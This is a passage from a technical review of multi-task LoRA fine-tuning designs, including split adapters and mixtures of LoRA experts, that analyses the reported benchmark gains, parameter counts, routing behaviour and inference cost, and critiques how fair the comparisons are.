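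On commonsense questions, Yang, Muhtar and colleagues report 82.1 for MTL-LoRA and 77.6 for LoRA, a gap of 4.5 points, but they took the LoRA score from another paper. When Ban and Ji ran both methods themselves on a newer model, the gap was 1.2 points. In the same test, MTL-LoRA, which shares $A$, scored 84.84, and ALoRA, which shares $B$, scored 84.81, so it made no visible difference which matrix was shared.

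Yang, Muhtar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the task from the adapter's output. It reached an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.79 with MTL-LoRA and 0.39 with plain LoRA. They say this confirms that the design reduces interference. But MTL-LoRA uses the task label to compute its output, so we would expect a classifier to be able to recover the label from it.

### Separate subspaces in one ordinary adapter

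Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ThanoRA*, try to keep tasks apart without adding any structure. They divide the rank of one LoRA adapter into a block for each task and a cooperative block for all of them:

$$BA=\sum_t B_tA_t+B_{\text{coop}}A_{\text{coop}}.$$

Before training, they run about 500 examples of each task through the model and find the directions in which each layer's weights respond most strongly to them. These directions become the starting values of the task's block. A task whose response is spread over more directions gets a larger share of the rank. With rank 64 and two tasks, for example, the cooperative block has rank 21. If the tasks' spread, measured as entropy, is 0.9 and 0.8, the published settings give them ranks of 26 and 16. During training, a penalty

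$$\lVert B_1^\top B_2\rVert_F^2+\lVert A_1A_2^\top\rVert_F^2$$

discourages the blocks from using the same directions. *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation* uses a gentler version for designs with a shared $A$, which mainly penalizes overlap between the weak components of the $B$ matrices.

After training, the blocks form one product $BA$, which the operator can merge into the base model, so ThanoRA adds no overhead and needs no task label at inference. It does need labeled examples to set up the blocks. In Liang and colleagues' tests, it ran each benchmark in 19 to 36 percent less time than HydraLoRA with three heads.

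The drawback of this simplicity is that no task is confined to its own block, since every example trains all the blocks and every input passes through all of them. Perpendicular blocks can still interfere, because block 2 changes the output for a task-1 input $x$ whenever $B_2A_2x$ is not zero. ThanoRA can represent exactly the same updates as plain LoRA of equal rank, so any gain has to come from a better starting point or a better path through training.

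Liang and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images and text, with 5,000 examples per dataset.

| Mixture | LoRA, rank 64 | ThanoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Icon questions and science questions | 82.54 | 84.41 |
| Chart questions and document questions | 31.45 | 32.22 |
| Two sets of text-only commonsense questions | 76.83 | 78.60 |
| All four image datasets | 55.66 | 56.45 |

The starting values account for 1.1 points of the gain in both the first and third mixtures, and the penalty adds 0.7 or 0.8.

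The first and last rows show how well ThanoRA protects tasks from additional ones. When the chart and document data joined the mixture, plain LoRA lost 3.8 points on icon questions and 2.3 on science questions. ThanoRA scored higher both before and after the addition, but it lost about as much, 4.0 and 2.4 points. It therefore looks more like a generally better adapter than one that isolates tasks. All methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, a fifteenth of the rate in Ban and Ji's experiments, and such a low rate could favor a method whose matrices start out pointing in useful directions.

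### One universal expert and several specific ones

The most literal way to split an adapter is to add a shared LoRA adapter to one that belongs to a single task. Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Multi-LoRA Experts*, did this for three tasks on text with images, which were to find named entities, relations between them, and events. Every example goes through the universal expert and through the expert for its own task:

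$$\Delta W_t\,x=g_1B_UA_Ux+g_2B_tA_tx.$$

A small gate sets $g_1$ and $g_2$ for each token, but the task label selects the specific expert. The universal expert has rank $r$, and each of the three specific experts has rank $r/3$.

These sizes happen to allow a parameter-matched comparison of joint and separate adapters, which is rare in this literature. The universal expert alone is a joint adapter of rank $r$, and the three specific experts alone are separate adapters that together match its size. The scores below are average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

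| Adapter | Parameters | Entities (3 datasets) | Relations (2) | Events (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal expert only | 19 million | 83.5 | 78.5 | 43.2 |
| Specific experts only | 19 million | 80.1 | 83.5 | 46.0 |
| Both, with all additions | 39 million | 84.7 | 86.0 | 47.6 |

Joint training improved results on entities but worsened them on relations and events. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain on entities to the smaller entity datasets, which fits the pattern that joint training helps most where data are scarce. Averaged over all seven datasets, the separate adapters were ahead by just 0.8 points, because gains and losses of several points on individual tasks largely cancelled out.

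The full design did better than either half on all seven datasets. Its scores summed to 521.3, compared with 493.7 for the universal expert and 499.3 for the specific experts. But it had twice as many parameters and included two changes to the training loss. One gives more weight to datasets on which the model is still far from the best published result, and removing it lowered the sum to 510.7. The other encourages the experts to share information, and removing it lowered the sum to 514.8. Replacing the gate with plain addition lowered the sum to 507.9.

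The paper's ablation doesn't include a universal expert of twice the rank, which would have shown how much of the gain is due to size. Yuan and colleagues do report that their full design gained little from ranks above the one they chose, which is some reason to doubt that size accounts for the whole gain.

It is also uncertain whether the universal expert holds the common knowledge. As long as the ranks allow it, one can add any matrix to the shared part and subtract it from every specific part without changing what the model computes, so training doesn't have to put common knowledge in the shared part. The gate's behavior is at least consistent with the intended division, since relations and events relied more on their own experts than entities did in the middle and upper layers.

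### Task labels and merging

The designs differ in what an operator must know about each request and in whether the trained adapter can disappear into the base weights.

| Design | Shared by all tasks | What varies | Task label at inference? | One merged model for all tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HydraLoRA | $A$ | Mix of $B$ matrices, set by a router | No | No |
| ALoRA | $B$ | Mix of $A$ matrices, set by a router | No | No |
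| MASA | $A$ and $B$ | Nothing | No | Yes |
| MTL-LoRA | $A$ and a set of $B$ matrices | $\Lambda_t$ and the weights of the $B$ matrices | Yes | No |
| ThanoRA | $A$ and $B$ | Nothing after the starting values | No | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Universal expert | Specific expert | Yes | No |

A task label is easy to supply when the software already knows which task it is performing, as an advertising system does, but it is a problem for a general assistant, where one question may involve several domains. A wrong label would send the question through parameters trained for another task.

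With MTL-LoRA, an operator who has reliable task labels could merge $\Delta W_t$ into a separate copy of the model for each task, since it is fixed once the task is known. But an operator with reliable labels could also pick among separate adapters, which take little storage. The argument for a label-dependent design therefore depends on its accuracy. In its own experiments, MTL-LoRA beat separate adapters by 2.5 points on GLUE with LLaMA2-7B and by about half a point on the advertising data.

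## Experiments that route each input among experts

A router can choose among complete LoRA adapters as well as among heads. These adapters are usually called experts, and the design is called a mixture of LoRA experts. The router can in principle send mathematics through one set of parameters and medicine through another without a task label. However, some mixtures have scored lower than one plain adapter of the same total rank. The experts also cannot be merged into the base model, because their weighting depends on the input.

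### How a mixture computes its output

Each of the $N$ experts has its own $A_i$ and $B_i$. For a layer input $x$, the output is

$$y=W_0x+\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i(x)\,B_iA_ix.$$

The router is usually one trainable matrix $W_g$ with a row for each expert. It computes a score for every expert, $h=W_gx$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}.$$

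Suppose a layer has two rank-1 experts, and the router's scores are the two numbers in $x$. Expert 1 copies the first number to the first output. Expert 2 adds the two numbers and writes the sum to the second output. For $x=(2,1)$, the experts produce (2, 0) and (0, 3). The scores 2 and 1 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the mixture adds 0.73 × (2, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 3) = (1.46, 0.81) to the layer's output. For $x=(1,2)$, the weights swap, and the mixture adds (0.27, 2.19).

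Top-$k$ selection runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. With $k=1$, the input (2, 1) goes through expert 1 alone, so only expert 1 is trained on it. Many designs then rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, as *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) describes. If $k=1$, the rescaled weight is always 1, so the router gets no gradient from the task loss, and such a design needs another way to train its router.

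Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Each Rank Could be an Expert*, prove that a mixture is the same as one larger adapter with adjustable ranks:

$$\sum_i g_i(x)B_iA_i=\tilde B\,G(x)\,\tilde A.$$

Here $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$ are the experts' matrices concatenated, and $G(x)$ is a diagonal matrix that contains each expert's weight once per rank of that expert. Eight rank-8 experts therefore form a rank-64 adapter whose ranks the router scales in blocks of eight.

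The two designs still differ in scale. A plain rank-64 adapter adds all eight blocks at full weight, while a mixture with equal softmax weights multiplies each by one eighth. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Make LoRA Great Again* that better scaling improves a mixture of LoRA experts without changing its architecture. A mixture and a plain adapter trained with the same settings may therefore differ in the size of their updates as well as in routing.

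### Routing by token, by input or by task

Many designs choose expert weights separately for each token, so drug names and arithmetic in the same question can use different experts. But in an ordinary left-to-right language model, a token's representation depends only on that token and the text before it. If a clinical note comes before the instruction, the expert weights for the note can't depend on whether the task is to summarize it or to find its billing code.

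A router can instead give the whole input one set of weights. mtLoRA, the design in *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, averages all the token representations and computes the weights from that average. The instruction then affects the weights wherever it appears in the input, although its effect may be small if the input contains a long document.

Zhou and colleagues give each task its own adapter and use the task label to select it. For inputs without labels, they train a router with an extra loss that encourages similar routing weights for examples of the same task and different weights for examples of different tasks. The router needs task labels only during training.

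### When the router favors a few experts

Routing collapse begins early in training, when some experts get slightly higher scores by chance. Top-$k$ selection sends these experts more tokens, so they learn faster and are selected even more often, while the others hardly train. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes collapse from a hardware problem, in which uneven routing across devices slows computation. Collapse is probably the greater concern for small adapters on a single device.

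The standard remedy is a load-balancing loss, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) writes as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_iP_i.$$

$f_i$ is the share of a batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and $n$ is the number of experts. With four experts in equal use, $n$ times the sum of $f_i P_i$ is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the result is 4. Since $f_i$ is a count, the gradient acts only through $P_i$, and it lowers the probabilities of the busiest experts most.

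A large $\lambda$ can harm task performance because the loss penalizes uneven use of the experts even when the data warrant it. Suppose 70 percent of the tokens are mathematics, three other domains supply 10 percent each, and the router gives each domain its own expert. The balancing term is then 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08, about twice its value under equal use. To lower it, the router must spread mathematics over several experts or make domains share them. Balancing can therefore undo the separation that routing was meant to provide, particularly when the domains differ in size.

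An alternative that needs no extra loss adds a bias to each expert's score. After each step, the bias rises by a small fixed amount for underused experts and falls by the same amount for overused ones. Zhao and colleagues used this method with 64 experts, eight of them active per token. The gap between the busiest expert's load and the average fell from 5.71 to 1.23. If these are multiples of the average load, as is usual for this measure, the busiest expert went from handling about 84 percent of all tokens to 28 percent. The model's score rose by only 0.34 percent, so severe imbalance did little damage in that test.

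### When experts become alike

Even when experts receive equal shares of the tokens, they can learn nearly the same thing. In HydraLoRA, for example, every head starts at zero. Because the heads share one $A$, each head's gradient for a given input is the same matrix multiplied by that head's routing weight. If the routing weights are nearly equal at first, the heads receive nearly equal updates.

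In *D2MoRA*, Zuo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared trained experts in LLaMA2-7B. HydraLoRA's heads, which share one $A$ matrix, were similar to one another, while the $B$ matrices of a mixture with separate $A$ matrices had an average cosine near zero. Zuo and colleagues conclude that sharing $A$ makes experts alike and that separate $A$ matrices keep them diverse. Their finding about HydraLoRA is sound, but its comparison with the other mixture is flawed. After one step, an expert's $B_i$ is proportional to $GA_i^\top$, where $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix. Two experts with independent random $A$ matrices would get $B$ matrices with a cosine near zero even if they had trained on identical examples.

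D2MoRA has several $A$ matrices and several $B$ matrices, with a router for each set, and a penalty on the cosines between matrices in the same set. On eight commonsense datasets it averaged 79.48 with the penalty and 78.51 without. Adding the penalty to HydraLoRA raised its score from 78.24 to 78.75. A plain rank-64 adapter with a similar number of trainable parameters (50.3 million, against 45.6 million for D2MoRA) scored 76.02. Making the penalty 100 times stronger lowered D2MoRA's score to 74.03, so making experts too different can also hurt performance.

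D2MoRA beat plain LoRA by 2.0 points even when each adapter was trained on only one of four datasets, so keeping tasks apart can't explain all of its advantage.

### Treating each rank as an expert

SMoRA, designed by Zhao and colleagues, divides one adapter as finely as possible by treating each of its 64 ranks as an expert. Each expert consists of one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, and the router picks eight for every token. Two related tasks can then share five ranks and differ in three, for example, which is impossible when ranks switch on and off in large blocks. In a preliminary test with 16 of 64 ranks active, scores rose as the blocks became smaller.

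Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on a combined dataset of general instructions, medicine, law, mathematics and code. All the mixtures of experts in the table have a total rank of 64.

| Adapter | Medicine | Law | MMLU | GSM8K | Code, 1 attempt | Code, 10 attempts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, rank 64 | 44.61 | 41.79 | 41.45 | 34.80 | 18.90 | 29.88 | 35.24 |
| Eight experts, best one used | 34.35 | 38.41 | 38.53 | 26.46 | 15.85 | 30.49 | 30.68 |
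| Eight experts, best two used | 39.71 | 39.65 | 39.92 | 31.39 | 15.24 | 25.00 | 31.82 |
| Eight experts, all used | 41.57 | 43.98 | 41.52 | 28.89 | 15.85 | 30.97 | 33.79 |
| SMoRA, eight ranks used | 43.81 | 45.20 | 41.70 | 34.95 | 18.90 | 35.37 | 36.66 |

The ordinary mixtures did worse than the plain adapter on average, and they scored 3 to 8 points lower on mathematics. This fits poorly with the idea that a joint adapter lacks routing. Zhao and colleagues attribute the plain adapter's weakness on general knowledge, law and medicine to task interference, but the plain adapter scored higher on medicine than any other method they tested. They trained no separate adapters, so the experiment doesn't measure interference directly.

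SMoRA beats the plain adapter by an average of 1.4 points. Nearly two-thirds of that lead comes from the last code column, where SMoRA's 5.5-point lead amounts to nine of 164 programming problems. Most of the rest comes from law.

A second test used 48 language tasks with 1,000 training examples each. SMoRA averaged 58.8, the plain rank-64 adapter 57.8 and a plain rank-8 adapter 52.9. The mixture that uses its best expert averaged 53.3 and the one that uses all eight averaged 55.4 (the published table swaps these two averages). With about 50 test examples per task, chance could move an average by nearly a point. SMoRA clearly beat the rank-8 adapter, but its lead over the rank-64 adapter is uncertain.

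SMoRA also uses more parameters than "eight active ranks" suggests, because its router has a row of weights for every rank. In a 4096 by 4096 layer, the router adds 262,144 parameters to the adapter's 524,288, which gives the same total as a plain rank-96 adapter. For each token, the layer uses the whole router and eight ranks, which together have as many parameters as a rank-40 adapter.

### A shared expert whose weight falls

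If experts see different inputs, each may have to learn the same basic knowledge separately. One solution is to add a shared expert that is always active. The simplest version gives it a fixed weight of 1, while the weights of the other selected experts add up to at most 1, so the shared expert dominates the mixture. *Adaptive Shared Experts with LoRA-Based Mixture of Experts for Multi-Task Learning* (Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which this version did worse than having no shared expert.

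Yang, Togo and colleagues let the router score the shared expert too, and apply one softmax to the scores of the shared and selected experts, so the shared expert's weight can change during training. For one of their tasks, the shared expert dominated most layers in the first of 40 epochs but had lost influence by the third, while the other experts became more specialized. They suggest that this decline reduces gradient conflict late in training, but they did not report measuring gradients.

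The experiment trained an image model on five tasks, such as labeling objects and finding edges, that share the same photographs. Each task had its own router and output layer, so the task had to be specified for each input. The table gives the average change relative to using a separate network for each task.

| Design | Active experts | Total parameters | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model without experts | – | 104 million | +2.68% |
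| 16 experts of rank 4 | 4 | 107 million | +6.06% |
| The same, one of them shared | 3 + 1 shared | 107 million | +7.49% |

The shared expert adds 1.4 percentage points at equal size, and almost half of that comes from edge detection. The gains over separate networks are weaker evidence, because those networks were of an older type with 11 million parameters. Even so, they estimated surface orientation better than any of the three joint models, with an average error of 15.4. Adding experts increased the error on that task, from 16.2 for the joint model without experts to 17.3 for the best mixture.

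### Matching inputs to experts by similarity

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAMoRA* that ordinary routers do not match inputs to what the experts are good at. Like HydraLoRA, SAMoRA has one $A$ and several heads, but it gives each head a trainable key of $r$ numbers. The router computes the cosine between $Ax$ and each key, divides it by a temperature and applies a softmax. An extra loss keeps each key close to a summary of its head's weights. The router is small because it works with $r$ numbers instead of the full input. With four heads at rank 8, it needs 32 weights, whereas an ordinary router in a layer with 4096 inputs would need 16,384.

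SAMoRA also multiplies the whole update by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the task, so that some tasks can change the model more than others. This scaling requires a task label. It can't resolve the plus-and-minus example, because a positive factor never reverses the sign of the output.

| Model and tasks | LoRA | HydraLoRA | MTL-LoRA | SAMoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, nine commonsense sets | 79.54 | 86.27 | 86.77 | 87.64 |
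| Qwen3-8B, nine commonsense sets | 88.64 | 88.48 | 88.69 | 89.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, seven GLUE tasks | 88.41 | 85.31 | 89.18 | 89.98 |

SAMoRA trained 0.15 to 0.18 percent of the model's parameters, while HydraLoRA and MTL-LoRA trained 0.16 to 0.20 percent. The large gap in the first row is unreliable because Shi, Chen and colleagues copied the LoRA score from another paper, where the adapter trained 2.09 percent of the parameters. The averages in the second row are recalculated from the scores on individual datasets. The published averages are 91.71 for SAMoRA and 88.64 for LoRA, but SAMoRA's nine scores don't average 91.71, and its actual lead is 0.8 points instead of 3.1.

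The GLUE comparison is the most informative because plain LoRA trained a similar share of parameters there (0.21 percent). SAMoRA leads by 1.6 points, and about four-fifths of that comes from two small datasets, CoLA and RTE. Replacing the new router with an ordinary one lowered SAMoRA's average from 89.98 to 89.36, while removing the task-dependent factor lowered it to 88.90. The task-dependent factor thus seems to have helped more than the new router's way of matching inputs to experts.

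### Pushing experts apart, and the limits of doing so

mtLoRA starts from a similar problem to the one Zuo and colleagues studied. Its developers trained a mixture of 16 experts on varied language tasks, tested it on Big-Bench Hard, and penalized overlap between the experts' $B$ matrices. A moderate penalty ($\lambda=0.25$) raised accuracy by 1.7 points, to 38.0 percent. At $\lambda=1$, accuracy fell by 1.8 points from that peak, back to about where it had started.

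The paper attributes the fall to routing, which it measures by entropy. With natural logarithms, entropy is zero when the router always gives one expert all the weight and 2.77 when all 16 experts get equal weight. Entropy rose from 2.62 to 2.67 under the strong penalty. According to the paper, forcing experts apart destroys knowledge they should share, which leaves the router less able to distinguish them.

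The evidence for this is thin. An entropy of 2.62 corresponds to an even spread over about 14 experts, so the router was barely selective to begin with, and the change is equivalent to adding less than one expert. Another possible explanation is that the model at $\lambda=1$ had not finished learning, since reaching the best result at $\lambda=0.25$ already took 1.4 times as many training steps as training without a penalty. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each $\lambda$, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Whatever the reason, this result and D2MoRA's drop under a strong penalty are together reasonable evidence that pushing experts apart helps only up to a point.

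mtLoRA has three remedies:

- **A selective penalty.** It splits each $B$ into singular components and multiplies the penalty on a component of strength $\sigma$ by $e^{-\sigma/\bar\sigma}$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average strength. A component three times as strong as average gets a factor of 0.05, and one a fifth as strong gets 0.82. Tasks can then share their strong directions.
- **Fine-grained routing.** The router divides the layer's outputs into groups and gives each expert a separate weight for every group. One expert can dominate some outputs while another dominates the rest.
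- **Block adapters.** The experts run alongside a whole attention or feed-forward block, to keep conflicts from spreading through the softmax in attention.

The ablation starts from HydraLoRA and covers two image datasets and two language benchmarks, with three random seeds.

| Design | Parameters | Training time | Aerial images | Species photos | MMLU | Big-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
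| HydraLoRA | 75.5 million | 95 min | 89.0 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 61.1 |
| Block adapters | 37.7 million | 63 min | 91.2 | 79.9 | 43.7 | 37.9 | 63.2 |
| Block adapters, selective penalty | 37.7 million | 66 min | 91.7 | 81.3 | 43.6 | 38.4 | 63.8 |
| Block adapters, fine-grained routing | 39.8 million | 66 min | 89.9 | 80.2 | 44.1 | 38.2 | 63.1 |
| All three | 39.8 million | 72 min | 91.0 | 81.5 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 63.9 |

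Moving the adapters accounts for three-quarters of the total gain, halves their size and cuts training time by a third. The selective penalty adds 0.6 points. Fine-grained routing adds nothing on average and lowers the score on aerial images by 1.3 points. The headline average of 64.0 uses the aerial score from the version without fine-grained routing. In a separate test on ordinary adapters, 32 output groups raised Big-Bench Hard accuracy from 35.5 to 37.7, but the router needed extra parameters equal to 1.93 percent of the model, more than all of HydraLoRA at 1.11 percent.

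### What the collapse to 2 percent measures

mtLoRA reports in its abstract that accuracy on aerial images falls from 88.2 to 2.0 percent as the number of tasks goes from 5 to 15. The drop comes from naively averaging the adapters of all the tasks, rather than from extreme task interference. With 15 tasks, each adapter contributes a fifteenth of its update, and the other 14 add changes meant for other tasks. On the instruction data, the same averaging gave 46.1 percent with 4 tasks, 40.5 with 8 and 16.0 with 16.

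These experiments don't test a single adapter trained on all the tasks together, which can adjust to such conflicts during training. The collapse shows a risk of merging many adapters without further training.

The same table lists a "single LoRA", which scored 94.5 percent on aerial images, 87.0 on species photos and 45.5 on the instruction data, compared with mtLoRA's best scores of 91.7, 81.5 and 44.5. The paper calls the single adapter an upper bound without multi-task learning, which suggests that a separate adapter was trained for each task, but the description isn't detailed enough to be sure. If so, mtLoRA still loses 1 to 5.5 points to negative transfer or to its own design. If one adapter was instead trained on all the tasks, the experts were unnecessary.

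### The cost at inference

Unlike a plain adapter, a routed one has no single $BA$ that the operator could merge into the base model. In the example with two experts, the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.73&0\\0.27&0.27\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{for }x=(2,1),\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.27&0\\0.73&0.73\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{for }x=(1,2).$$

Adding either matrix to the base model would be wrong for the other input. The router and the experts must therefore run separately every time. (mtLoRA's block adapters couldn't merge even without a router, since no single weight matrix spans a whole attention block.)

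Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *AdaFuse*, report what this costs when LLaMA2-7B answers one query at a time.

| Model | Time per generated token | Extra parameters | Extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B alone | 2.4 ms | – | – |
| With PESC | 8.5 ms | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| With MoRAL | 8.6 ms | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| With MOLA | 25.3 ms | 4.9% | 0.6% |

Three routed designs made generation take 3.5 to 10.5 times as long, although they added less than 1 percent to the arithmetic. The extra time is spent starting many small operations on the graphics card, each of which takes a fixed time to start, however little it computes. In one MoRAL layer, the adapters took 0.05 milliseconds, while the much larger frozen matrix took 0.03. Serving many queries together would probably spread the startup time across them and reduce the slowdown. The measurements seem to come from *LoRA-Switch* (2024),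 which describes the same test and gives the same time for the base model.

Merging the chosen experts into each layer just before use reduced the time to 4.5 milliseconds, still 88 percent above the base model. In AdaFuse, a router at the first adapted layer picks two experts for each token and applies that choice to every layer, so one operation can merge all the chosen experts. This made generation about 2.4 times as fast as with the other routed designs, with comparable accuracy. However, a token can't use different experts in different layers.

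Other methods need no router at deployment. *Improving Recursive Transformers with Mixture of LoRAs* (2025) replaces the experts with one weighted average for deployment and fine-tunes that average with the router switched off. *FURINA* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2025) also trains without a router. All its experts are always active, but each has normalized weights, so its output is large only when the input points in a direction the expert responds to. An extra loss encourages a few experts to dominate for each token. Since no weight depends on the input, the experts add up to one ordinary adapter that the operator can merge.

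FURINA's accuracy averaged 83.6 across seven commonsense datasets and three models, compared with 83.1 to 83.5 for three routed mixtures and 78.8 for plain LoRA at the same total rank of 128. Han and colleagues report a latency of about 800 milliseconds for FURINA and 6,000 to 14,500 for the mixtures, but they ran FURINA and the mixtures on different serving software, so the ratio is weak evidence about the effect of routing itself. After training, FURINA can represent exactly the same updates as the plain rank-128 adapter it beat by 4.8 points, so its advantage must come from how it trains.

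## Comparisons with equal parameters and tuned learning rates

The gains reported for split and routed adapters depend heavily on the plain adapter they are compared with. In *From Isolation to Alignment*, Liu, Chang and Wu (2025) gave a single plain adapter a higher rank, and it matched HydraLoRA and similar designs on problems unlike the training tasks. Some designs with several heads still scored higher on the trained tasks, but every method used the same learning rate. A 2026 study that tuned the learning rate separately for nine other LoRA variants found that none performed much better than plain LoRA.

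### A plain adapter with a higher rank

In HydraLoRA's original test on mixed tasks, the plain adapter had less than a fifth of HydraLoRA's parameters. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a rank-30 adapter, again training on ten groups of language tasks and testing on Big-Bench Hard. R-LoRA and M-LoRA are variants of HydraLoRA.

| Adapter | Published share of model | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
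|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.06% | 37.05 | 40.73 |
| LoRA, rank 30 | 0.34% | 42.21 | 45.02 |
| HydraLoRA | 0.34% | 41.46 | 44.31 |
| R-LoRA | 0.34% | 42.24 | 44.96 |
| M-LoRA | 0.32% | 42.83 | 46.16 |

With a higher rank, the plain adapter went from trailing HydraLoRA to leading it by 0.7 points on both models. That lead is about the size of the sampling error on Big-Bench Hard's roughly 6,500 questions, so the result is best treated as a tie.

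The plain adapter probably had fewer parameters than the table shows. All these adapters change only the query and value matrices, and a rank-30 adapter on those matrices in LLaMA2-7B has 0.23 percent as many parameters as the model. It would need rank 44 to match HydraLoRA's size.

The results on Qwen2.5-7B support the same conclusion but seem less reliable. A plain rank-10 adapter scored 49.51, HydraLoRA 49.12 and R-LoRA 49.51. However, the plain adapter scored only 46.66 at rank 8 and 48.18 at rank 9. The 1.3-point gain from the tenth rank is odd, because each added direction should matter less than the ones before it. Some of these differences may be due to chance, in which case the exact tie between the rank-10 adapter and R-LoRA is partly luck.

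### Trained tasks and unseen tasks

Big-Bench Hard contains none of the training tasks. Liu and colleagues also trained adapters on eight sets of questions covering reading, commonsense, science and school mathematics. When they tested these adapters on new questions from the same eight sets, the ranking changed. The table includes LoRAMoE, a mixture of complete LoRA experts, and Align-LoRA, the paper's own method. For the two right-hand columns, the adapters were trained on a smaller mixture of five tasks.

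| Adapter | Trained tasks, Qwen2.5-3B | Trained tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | Unseen tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | Unseen tasks, LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 10 | 76.48 | 80.48 | 48.36 | 44.89 |
| LoRAMoE | 77.05 | 80.97 | 47.18 | 44.18 |
| HydraLoRA | 76.80 | 80.86 | 47.38 | 44.03 |
| R-LoRA | 77.99 | 81.74 | 48.32 | 45.01 |
| M-LoRA | 78.51 | 82.46 | 48.44 | 45.35 |
| Align-LoRA | 80.06 | 83.95 | 50.28 | 48.84 |

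Plain LoRA comes last on the trained tasks but beats LoRAMoE and HydraLoRA on the unseen ones. HydraLoRA's lead of 0.3 or 0.4 points on the trained tasks could be noise, and LoRAMoE had half as many parameters again as the plain adapter. R-LoRA's lead is more convincing. Over three runs on Qwen2.5-3B it averaged 79.01, against 76.44 for plain LoRA, and each method's scores varied by only about 0.2 points. (The paper doesn't explain why the single R-LoRA score in the table is a full point below the average of the repeated runs.)

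The two tests might disagree because the router and heads help more on trained tasks than on unfamiliar problems. On a trained task, the router receives inputs like those it learned from, and a head can fit that task's answer format and typical questions. On an unfamiliar problem, no head is the right one and the router's weights are close to a guess, so performance depends on whatever the adapter learned that is useful in general.

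The tie on Big-Bench Hard shows that adapter size alone can explain HydraLoRA's original result on that benchmark. It doesn't show that separating tasks is useless, because only the test on trained tasks measures interference directly.

It is unclear whether the adapters in the eight-task test were the same size. Liu and colleagues describe using one head per task. But the paper lists HydraLoRA, R-LoRA and the plain adapter all at 0.45 percent of parameters in Qwen2.5-3B, and for HydraLoRA and R-LoRA that figure fits three heads of rank 4. With eight heads, both would have had more than twice as many parameters as the plain adapter.

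In *MoDE*, Ning, Lara and colleagues (2024) give better evidence for routing. They trained Gemma 2B on 756 English tasks at once, tested it on held-out examples of the same tasks, and scored its answers by their overlap with a reference answer. MoDE shares one $A$ among its experts, as HydraLoRA does. But it has a separate router for each rank, so each of the $r$ numbers in $Ax$ can be multiplied by its own mix of the experts' $B$ columns.

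| Adapter | Size relative to model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 64 | 6.31% | 56.11 |
| 16 LoRA experts of rank 4 | 7.62% | 57.77 |
| MoDE, 16 choices for each of 4 ranks | 6.64% | 60.00 |
| MoDE, 4 choices for each of 4 ranks | 1.90% | 60.18 |

The smallest of these four adapters scored highest, so extra parameters can't explain MoDE's lead. The plain adapter could have been poorly tuned, since every method used a learning rate of 0.001 and Ning and colleagues tested the plain adapter at only one rank. MoDE's scores across seven sizes range from 58.9 to 60.9 with no consistent relation to size, so a difference of about one point may be noise, though a four-point lead is less likely to be.

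### R-LoRA and M-LoRA

R-LoRA began as an attempt to make HydraLoRA's heads less alike. Liu, Chang and Wu (2025), in *R-LoRA*, found an average cosine of about 0.8 between them after training on five tasks. They made two changes:

- Each head starts from its own random values. To keep the model's first outputs close to those of the pretrained model, they subtract the starting update from the frozen weights.
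- Each head has its own dropout, which sets a random part of $Ax$ to zero at every training step. No two heads then see quite the same input.

With $D_i$ for head $i$'s dropout and $g_i$ for its routing weight, the adapter's output in training is

$$\sum_i g_i(x)\,B_i\,D_i(Ax).$$

The similarity between heads fell below 0.7. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, HydraLoRA averaged 72.69 over five tasks. Dropout alone raised the average to 73.02, random starting values alone raised it to 72.98, and both together raised it to 73.59. The two changes seem about equally useful.

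M-LoRA keeps both changes but removes the router and adds the heads together. It beat R-LoRA in all six columns of the two tables above that include both, although removing the router should have made results worse if tasks needed specialized heads. M-LoRA's heads were also far more alike, with median cosine similarities above 0.85. Liu and colleagues describe the heads as working together, having learned what the tasks share.

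Once training ends and dropout is off, M-LoRA's heads add up to a single $B$, as HydraLoRA's do under fixed equal weights, so M-LoRA is then one ordinary adapter. At rank 4, its total change to the pretrained weights has rank at most 8, counting the starting values that were subtracted, so a plain rank-8 adapter can represent every such change. Yet with Qwen2.5-7B and the ten task groups, M-LoRA scored 49.74 on Big-Bench Hard and the plain rank-8 adapter scored 46.66. Neither capacity nor specialization can explain this 3.1-point difference, so it must come from how the two adapters train.

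Step size is one candidate. Without a router, all heads receive nearly the same gradient, which also explains why they end up alike. Their sum then moves several times as far per step as a single $B$ would, as in MASA. (The paper mostly describes the heads as summed, but once as averaged, and averaging would not lengthen the step.)

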